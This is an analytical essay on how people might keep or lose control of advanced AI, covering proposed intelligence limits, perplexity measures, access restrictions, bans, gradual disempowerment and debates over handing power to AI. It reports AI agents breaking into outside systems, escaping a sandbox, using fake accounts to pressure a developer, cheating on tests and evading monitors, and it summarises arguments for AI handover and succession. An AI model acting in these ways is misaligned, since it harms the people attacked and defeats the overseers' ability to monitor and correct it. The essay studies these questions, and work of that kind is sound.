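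People who fear a loss of control can point to how late the companies discovered these problems. OpenAI did not know that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company. Anthropic did not discover until August that the early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and its tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was in Mythos 5. A much more capable system might do irreversible harm in seven months, or hide the evidence, which these agents mostly did not try to do.

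The better scores of late 2026 cannot settle the matter, because both sides would predict them. If training works, newer models should misbehave less in tests. If MIRI is right that a system with bad goals would behave well until it had a real chance to take over, a sufficiently capable one should also score better. There is no good evidence that any present model is waiting for such a chance, and the agents of July 2026 were far too open about their cheating to be doing so. It would be more informative to measure how a model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. The obvious source is records of real work, if companies let outsiders read them.

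## Whether control depends on how far AI exceeds people

People might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if records of real work showed it to be well aligned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026 that perfect alignment might not be enough, since "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

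The claim is plausible because controlling an AI system requires knowing when to stop it as well as being able to. Suppose a system that runs a national power grid, and stops whenever its engineers tell it to, proposes a million changes to the network. The engineers can refuse, but none of them can follow the plan well enough to know whether they should. An aligned system would explain the plan honestly, but any explanation short enough to read would omit nearly everything, and the system would choose what to omit.

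On the other hand, people already direct experts they don't understand. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still get a second opinion or compare survival rates. Checking work can also be much easier than doing it, as the machine-checked proofs of 2026 show. The gap in ability therefore matters most when people have no independent check and would discover a mistake too late. The engineers could try the changes in one town first, but nobody could run a small trial of a fifty-year plan for the whole economy.

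Perfect alignment is also the least worrying case. A perfectly aligned system would keep to plans people could understand, if that mattered to them. A slightly misaligned system might not, and people who couldn't understand its plans probably wouldn't notice the misalignment.

### OpenAI's two principles

Altman and Brockman's first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Their second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can still reliably monitor what a model is doing.

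OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they give no timetable and no role to governments. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but companies that choose their own limit will be tempted to set it just above their next model.

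The monitoring test is the most promising part because it directly measures something people need for control, but it is hard to carry out. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that people can no longer learn how the models behave when they think nobody is watching. The researcher expects future experiments to reveal almost nothing new and concludes that slowing down will not be enough. That seems too pessimistic because models still misbehave in so many tests. But a company could pass the monitoring test with a model that behaves well only because it knows about the monitor.

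The test would also need a numerical threshold. If a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and a company's agents attempt a thousand a day, about ten a day will get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each one can do.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss L, the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text:

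perplexity = e^L

Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

On OpenAI's own code, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model that began to make mathematical breakthroughs. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He admits he doesn't know what those capabilities will be. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at a loss of 0.70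 would therefore be a guess about where the danger starts.

Companies also can't compare their scores directly. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but companies also test on different texts. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that the two companies' curves can be compared by shape but not by height.

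A deeper problem with limiting AI's intelligence "relative to people" is that we may have no way to measure the gap yet. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so we can't tell how large the step from one model to the next is. If so, we can't measure how far a model is above people either. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, doesn't help, because a brilliant scientist may be poor at that task.

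#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures but argued against basing a limit on perplexity, which leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, while o3 scored 149. A falling limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

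Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could avoid the limit by changing its training in ways that make the loss worse without making the model weaker. Even an honest company would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

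Some evidence suggests that a limit on perplexity would gain people some time but would not keep AI at a fixed distance from them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the most capable of these models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models, and the delay could be shorter if those companies moved their researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

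Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic has adopted one rule that doesn't require measuring intelligence. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. That is a short wait compared with the roughly seven months Anthropic took to discover one of its break-ins.

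### Restricting access instead

A highly intelligent system with no way to act can do little harm, while a fairly stupid one in charge of a missile base could do a great deal. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, builds on this idea. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, describes a system's power to affect the world as

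I × K × C + K × C + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is access, meaning the actions that the system's permissions, tools and authority allow. Each runs from 0 to 1. A superintelligence (I = 1) with moderate knowledge (0.5) and little access (0.1) scores 0.2. A much less intelligent system (0.2) with the same knowledge and wide access (0.8) scores 1.28, more than six times as much. If access is zero, so is the total. The formula is an assumption and not a measurement, but it explains why Luuk would restrict what AI systems may do and know before restricting how intelligent they are.

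Luuk also argues that intelligence speeds up discovery less than people fear, because experiments take time. In the model, a system picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are any good, it picks a good one with probability

β + (1 − β) × r

When r is 0.1, a system with β = 0.9 picks good ideas about 4.8 times as often as one with β = 0.1. This advantage can't exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1), however rare good ideas become. In simulations where each test took 100 times as long, even a system that always chose the best idea took about 95 times as long to finish.

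The ninefold ceiling depends on ordinary researchers having a β of 0.1. If their β were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900. The model also assumes that greater intelligence never makes a test quicker or more informative, although a clever scientist can sometimes rule out a hundred ideas with one experiment. Luuk's results support the view that experiments would slow any system, but they can't show by how much.

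#### When a system can talk its way in

Persuasion is a harder case for Luuk's approach because it turns intelligence into access. Suppose a system may only send written advice to the manager of a chemical plant. It has almost no direct access to the plant, but it can do whatever it can persuade the manager to do. Mythos 5 tried something similar when it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. In the formula, C would rise with I, and restricting access would work only if people could resist the system's arguments.

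Requiring several people to approve a dangerous action is a good defence against a moderately persuasive AI system, but a much weaker one against the superintelligence that Altman and Brockman have in mind. If a system has a 10% chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. If it has a 60% chance with each person, the chance of persuading all three rises to about 22%. The true figure could be higher, since an argument that convinces one engineer may well convince the next.

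#### Work that is wholly digital

Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker for work done entirely on computers, where a system may be able to test thousands of ideas in an hour. This includes hacking and most AI research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained unauthorized access by looking for flaws in software. Limiting a system's permissions offers little protection if the system can find a flaw in the program that enforces those limits.

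Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop", so that a digital system must wait for something slower. A bank might require an employee to turn a physical key before a large transfer. In the simulations, adding required approvals to digital work reduced the more intelligent system's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. But the model treats an approval only as a delay, and a real system might find a way to bypass the approval.

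Companies can restrict what a model has access to now, without agreeing on a measure of intelligence. But every business that uses the model has to apply the restrictions, and customers want agents that can do more. If someone steals the model, the thief decides what access it gets. A limit on training needs only a few companies to cooperate, and if they do, no one has the dangerous model to misuse. It is better to use both kinds of limit, since each guards against some of the other's failures.

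### Not building superintelligence at all

Some people would go further and ban superintelligence. MIRI thinks governments could still avert catastrophe if they responded aggressively enough. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

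In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

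#### What the law would forbid

Critics object that the definition covers existing systems, as in Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). But a ban on superintelligence alone might come too late, because a company might not discover that it had broken the law until it had built the system. Legislators therefore have to forbid systems that show earlier warning signs, but the earlier the sign, the more likely it is that useful systems already show it. They could reduce the problem by forbidding only systems that combine superhuman ability, wide generality and the freedom to act alone. That would allow a program that only designs medicines, though engineers might later connect several permitted programs into a forbidden one.

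#### How to enforce it

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever once wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. They argued that it would be hard to stop because the benefits are enormous, it costs less to build each year, and more groups are able to try. If they were right, OpenAI's new promise that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control would not prevent anyone else from building it.

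Inspectors could begin with large data centres, which are hard to hide. But as algorithms improved, inspecting only those would gradually stop being enough. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two thirds every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. Governments would then have to monitor much smaller computers or restrict research into algorithms, and either would intrude far more on ordinary science and business. So a ban may be easiest to enforce in its first few years.

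#### What rivals would do

A country that stopped might only hand the lead to a rival. Suppose two countries believe that whoever builds superintelligence has an 80% chance of keeping control of it. Success is worth +10 to the builder and −10 to its rival, and losing control costs both of them 100. The possible results for one country are then:

| Who builds it | Expected value |
|---|---|
| This country | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 |
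| The rival | 0.8 × (−10) − 0.2 × 100 = −28 |
| Neither | 0 |

Two rival countries would both be better off if neither built an AI it might lose control of. But a country that expects its rival to build one would rather build it first, so fear of losing control isn't enough to prevent a race. Each side needs a way to check that the other has stopped.

Countries have less incentive to race if haste makes control less likely. If racing reduced a country's chance of keeping control to 60%, building first would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, and the country would do better to let a careful rival win. If control were almost impossible, as MIRI believes, winning would bring almost no advantage. Governments have the most reason to race if they expect to control superintelligence, so evidence that they could not would make a ban easier to negotiate.

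## Losing control by delegation, and giving it up by choice

A race could lead people to lose control even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order. Companies and governments might give AI one job after another, each time because it did the job better or more cheaply, until people had little say in how society ran. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Losing control this way wouldn't require superintelligence, a hidden plan, or anyone deciding to give up power. Other people think humanity should deliberately hand power to AI once it has earned enough trust.

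### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Ideas spread only if people repeat them. People can therefore strike, refuse orders or stop listening, which gives them some power even over rulers who don't care about them. If AI took over these roles, any institution that kept people in them for the people's benefit would be at a competitive disadvantage.

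Suppose two shipping companies start out the same size. One lets AI systems set prices, choose routes and sign contracts. The other has managers check every important decision, which slows it down. The first earns 10% a year on its capital, the second earns 6%, and both reinvest everything. After t years, the careful company's share of their combined capital is

1/(1 + (1.10/1.06)^t)

This falls from a half at the start to about a quarter after 30 years and about 2% after a century. The careful company still grows almost sixfold in the first 30 years. Its disempowerment is relative, meaning it has more than before but matters less. Kulveit and colleagues also consider absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need.

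If every industry delegates its work to AI, the government will depend less on workers. Suppose national income rises from 100 to 1,000 while total wages fall from 60 to 50, and the government taxes all income at 30%. The share of its revenue that comes from wages falls from 60% (18 of 30) to 5% (15 of 300). The government can easily afford to support everyone, and it may do so. But a general strike, which would once have stopped the country, now threatens only that 5%. If AI also runs the police and the tax office, they will have no human officials who could refuse an unjust order.

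Voters could still elect a party that promised to put people back in charge. But by then AI might write most of the news and advise most voters, and the companies that owned it would profit from leaving things as they were. Ministers would warn that a country that slowed down would fall behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another like this, so that people could not easily use one to repair the others.

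Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, and many political scientists think this helps rulers avoid democracy. Norway, however, was an established democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive for decades on money that doesn't come from people's work. But oil can't do the work of journalists or police officers, so Norway's government still needs its citizens in ways that a government with advanced AI might not.

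Some evidence of cultural dependence already exists. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes recognising the style of Anthropic's model Claude in videos, conference slides and emails from people who present the words as their own. Those people could still stop using Claude, and the employment studies of 2026 found nothing like the fall in wages in the example. *Gradual Disempowerment* is best read as an argument about where incentives lead, and it depends on the assumption that institutions that want to be careful can't agree to be careful together.

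### Control as getting what you want

People might be able to stop every AI system and still be unable to get much done. For example, a customer can close a company's chatbot at any time, but doing so won't get them a refund.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as people's ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them, rather than their ability to make a machine do what they want. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook, and so stays hungry. The goals also can't be things that would happen anyway, since wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over it.

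They list four things that control requires. A hospital that uses AI to manage its waiting lists could lose any of them.

| What control requires | How the hospital might lose it |
|---|---|
| People can set goals and change them | A long contract fixes the software's target, and nobody at the hospital can alter it |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | The software reports waiting times but not the patients who gave up and went home |
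| Enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way | The software makes 5,000 decisions a day, and managers have time to check 50 |
| Parts whose aims fit together | Each department's AI shortens its own queue by sending patients to another department |

The software in these cases is far from superintelligent, and it might obey every order to stop. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can partly lose control to ordinary AI, and that this has long been possible. People can also lose control without AI gaining it, because disruption alone can be enough.

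They add that whether people have control depends on which people and what level of decision we consider. A train passenger doesn't steer but does choose where to go. The owners of an AI company might get everything they wanted from a system that left the rest of the country helpless.

The definition is useful because it covers harms that a test of the off switch would miss, but it is so broad that a power cut or a badly run ministry could count as a loss of control. Whether a loss is dangerous depends on how severe it is and how long it lasts, two measures that Chin and colleagues note in earlier work by Stix and colleagues. The hospital can change its supplier when the contract ends, but a society that had closed its medical schools because AI did all the doctors' work would need many years to recover.

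The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, although "there are still clouds and trees and cats" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). People might then keep all their current legal powers without knowing how to use them.

### Owners, laws and honest advisers

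People could lose their jobs but still keep their power if they owned the machines. In the example of the country whose wages fell to 50, the other 950 of national income goes to whoever owns the capital. If citizens owned the capital in equal shares, they would be rich and could dismiss any company's managers.

This would help a great deal, but ownership is a legal right that someone has to enforce. A government that no longer needed its citizens could tax the shares away or cancel them. Owners also need to understand roughly what managers are doing, or they won't know when to dismiss them. And most people today own too little capital to live on, so the wealth would have to be spread widely before its current owners became powerful enough to prevent it.

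Laws could reserve certain decisions for people, for example by requiring a human judge in every trial. But the power to decide could become a formality. The British monarch still has to approve every act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708. An official who must approve 200 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and may soon find it easier to agree. Such laws would do more good if they also gave officials the time and training to disagree. Countries might still fear that these rules would weaken them against rivals, which is also an obstacle to a ban on superintelligence.

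A more hopeful suggestion is that everyone could have an aligned AI adviser to warn them of what they were losing, but advice that serves each person's interests can still leave everyone worse off. An honest adviser to the careful shipping company might tell it to stop checking decisions, because otherwise its rival will leave it far behind. Both companies' owners might prefer that both keep checking, but neither can bring that about alone.

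Advisers could also help with this problem by drafting an agreement between the companies and watching for cheating, far more cheaply than lawyers can. If they served their clients' long-term interests, and the clients listened, competition would be much less of a trap than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Alignment would then protect people only if it covered what they want as a group as well as what each of them asks for.

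### Alexander's case for handover

If people are going to delegate most decisions anyway, it might be better to do so openly and choose the terms. Scott Alexander defends a view like this in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). Parekh explains in *AI* (2026), a newsletter about the dispute, that Alexander distinguishes this view from wanting AI to replace humanity. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think aligned AI might serve those interests best if it held power.

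Alexander treats government as a service that AI could provide. Most people don't want to run the water supply themselves, and they judge it by whether clean water comes out of the tap. By the same reasoning, if AI judges reached fairer verdicts and AI ministers prevented more famines, insisting on human ones would lead to more deaths.

His five versions, as Parekh lists them, run from limited roles for AI to complete rule:

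| Version | What the name refers to |
|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Turkish officers who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's republic and sometimes removed elected governments |
| President Claude | An office in an existing constitution |
| Parliament of Angels | A body whose members share power |
| Night Watchman | A state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone |
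| God | A ruler with no limits |

How much an AI would decide is a separate question from whether people could remove it, and an AI with a narrow role can be harder to remove than one with a broad role. A President Claude might decide a great deal, but if voters could dismiss it at the next election, they would still have the final say. A night watchman would decide much less, but to do its job it would have to be stronger than every army and criminal gang, so nobody could remove it if it turned out to be flawed.

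Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands Alexander to favour the last version, provided people have first satisfied themselves that the godlike AI is fully aligned. They could then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". If an AI certainly wanted the best for everyone and knew how to achieve it, refusing its help would be hard to justify. But people would have to be certain of this before they gave the AI power, and tests of a system without power may not show how it would behave once it had some.

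The comparison with a service also leaves out how people decide what they want from government. Customers of a water company already know they want clean water, but citizens work out what they want from government through elections, protests and arguments. In Chin and colleagues' terms, an automated service can help people achieve their goals, while the godlike version would also take over setting them.

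Even the narrower claim that AI would govern better depends on more than ability. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that AI could make agencies more capable without making them more effective. If an agency's incentives stay the same, it may use AI to write better justifications for the decisions it would have made anyway. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also reject the promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Broughel's objection is strong against a President Claude that worked through today's agencies, but it has less force against a godlike ruler, which could replace both the agencies and their incentives.

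### Consent and permanent losers

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, had recently moved to San Francisco when she wrote *Handing over humanity*. She found that even in the happiest futures that people in AI described to her, humans would live in comfort but no longer decide where their civilisation was going. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule.

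A supporter of handover could answer that no government has everyone's consent, and that nobody alive voted for the constitution of the United States. But Americans can amend their constitution, while an irreversible handover would bind every later generation. Even a referendum wouldn't fully solve this. If 70% of the world's eight billion people voted yes, the other 2.4 billion would spend their lives under a ruler they had rejected and could never vote out.

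The supporter might add that a fully aligned AI would give power back if people asked for it. That would make a handover much less frightening, but people would be relying on the AI's goodwill rather than their own power, and if they had misjudged the AI, they would find out when it refused to give power back.

Jack Despain Zhou attacks the idea of full alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI once proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Zhou replies that no such volition exists, because each person, like each society, is a coalition of competing wishes. He argues that a permanent peace between those wishes would create "permanent losers", who would be right to resist. Zhou concludes that nobody can trust any single power with authority over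 everyone, and says he does not consent.

A simple vote shows part of the difficulty. Suppose three towns must decide how to use a valley.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | Reservoir | Housing | Park |
| Town B | Housing | Park | Reservoir |
| Town C | Park | Reservoir | Housing |

Suppose an AI must choose between a reservoir, housing and a park for three towns. Two towns prefer the reservoir to housing, two prefer housing to the park, and two prefer the park to the reservoir. The AI could not simply do what the majority wanted, because whichever option it chose, two towns would prefer another. It would need another rule, and whoever chose that rule would decide the result.

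As with Arrow's theorem, the lack of a perfect method doesn't rule out AI government any more than it rules out parliaments. Zhou's argument is strongest against making an arrangement permanent. Town B can live with losing this year if it can campaign for housing again later. An AI that kept elections going and enforced the results might meet this objection, but one that permanently arranged the world as it saw fit would not.

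### The dispute of November 2026

Teslo estimated that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. Nobody has tested these figures with a survey. They may also include people with quite different attitudes. Teslo quotes one person at a leading AI company, for example, who said that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but saw no other way for things to go once superintelligence existed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls handover the "silent consensus" of AI safety circles, but the alignment researcher Jan Leike denies that it is one.

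The argument became a public quarrel between companies on 25 November, days after Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said some employees thought people would, and in many cases should, hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Axios also cited an old company slide, released in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

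Anthropic's spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei responded the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to 凤凰网's Chinese report *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he argued that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, and that even if a dictator or a machine governed more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

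Amodei opposes handing over government to AI, but he distinguishes this from automating particular tasks. His examples, reported by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thinks letting AI do such work is often clearly desirable and will save many lives. He would consider slowing or stopping automation if it threatened severe job losses or let AI develop more powerful AI with too little supervision.

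The distinction makes sense for a single task. A passenger in a self-driving car gives up the steering wheel but still chooses the destination. It is harder to apply to some of Amodei's earlier remarks. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. He said these judgements could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

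Gradual disempowerment is a more general problem for the distinction between losing control and giving it up. Automating a tax form, a benefits decision or a police patrol does not hand over government, but a state that has automated all of them may depend on AI so completely that its elected ministers can do little without it.

Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had both opposed a handover to AI earlier in the month. Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future" and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". He and Greg Brockman then proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and found it hard to imagine people controlling unrestrained AI self-improvement.

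Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents that do more and more work without supervision, and both companies are trying to automate AI research. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). All the companies had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions feeds public anger at the technology.

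#### Williams's doubts

The writer Connor Williams does not accept Amodei's denial. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), he argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh, for example, lists Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff". In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Williams had already criticised effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, as too close to AI companies and too open to giving AI the future.

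The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a different conclusion about Amodei, writing that the denial matched every other public statement by Amodei that he knew of. He also doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval. On this evidence, it is fairer to take Amodei at his word about what he wants. Williams's doubts are more persuasive as a warning about what Anthropic may end up doing. A company can sincerely oppose handover while building systems that make it likely, and a colleague who expects a handover may be describing that outcome.

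### Whether the only alternative is not to build it

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. Except for not building superintelligence, every alternative he has seen seems to him either worse than handover or too unstable to last.

There is a good argument for this. Suppose many countries have superintelligent AI that obeys them. A general who insists on understanding each move will lose to one who lets the AI decide, so every country has a reason to let its AI decide. One government could prevent this by defeating all its rivals, but then a few people would rule everyone else with an army that never disobeyed. Many people would consider that worse than rule by a well-meaning machine.

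The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed that people could stay in charge by using AI to monitor other AI, and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type, but points out that the plan needs a cap on the speed of progress and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

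This is a serious weakness, but a ban has it too. Either approach needs rival companies and countries to accept a limit and check that the others respect it. If they could cooperate well enough to prevent superintelligence for decades, they might also be able to build it slowly, restrict what it could do and keep some decisions for people. Mowshowitz is right that nobody has shown how to make such an arrangement last. That is a reason not to start yet, but it doesn't show that such an arrangement is impossible.

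A ban has one clear advantage over handover, because people can change their minds about it later. If they refuse to build superintelligence for twenty years and then decide they were too cautious, they will have lost twenty years of its benefits, which could include cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year. But if they hand over power and then decide they were too trusting, they may be unable to take it back.

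Gradual disempowerment would remain a problem even if nobody built superintelligence. The AI in the shipping company only had to be cheaper and faster than a manager. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting AI's influence where it becomes excessive, and strengthening people's influence. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of their own research they have automated. These reports would show the process at work in one industry, but governments would still have to decide how much automation was too much.

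## AI as the next step of evolution

Successionists, unlike supporters of handover, would accept AI replacing humanity, and many of them call this the next step of evolution. The phrase combines a forecast with a preference. Someone can predict that AI will replace humanity without accepting it, just as a doctor can predict a patient's death. Accepting replacement means not trying to prevent it, and wanting it means choosing it even if humanity could otherwise continue.

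### From Samuel Butler to Elon Musk

The idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, treated machines as a new kingdom of life. Butler argued that machines evolved through their usefulness to people, as animals evolve through natural selection, and gave the example of the pocket watch, which had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and thought people would probably be better off. Machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and build them, at least until they could reproduce by themselves. The letter is partly a joke, so it is hard to know whether Butler was serious when he ended it by calling for "war to the death" against machines.

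In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec drew on a theory that the first living things were clay crystals, which gave rise to DNA and were then replaced by it. He thought human culture might similarly pass from bodies to machines, though he did not want a war. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay by Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes Moravec as saying he was less alarmed than many because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form".

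Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, expected people to fight over whether to build godlike machines. *The Artilect War* (2005) describes a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build them, and "Terrans", who want to stop the Cosmists. He thought the conflict could kill billions of people, but sided with the Cosmists.

The views of Google's co-founder Larry Page are known mainly through other people. In his book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark recalls that at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution (Landymore, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*). Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its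 takeoff to his connections*). Page then called him a "specieist", and Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Both men say Page welcomed digital life, but only Musk reports the remark about extinction, and he had a reason to present himself in court as humanity's defender.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has publicly argued for succession. According to a summary posted by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, he told a conference in Shanghai in 2023 that trying to stop it was futile and that people should plan the transfer of power. The abstract of a later talk of his, *The future of AI*, calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces his exchange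 with a Wall Street Journal writer, who asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that he thought it would be OK if people really were holding the universe back.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its followers want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible because they believe the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Verdon has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective and wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far above humanity that people would want it to take over. He compares humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness,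 and asks whether AI could carry it further.

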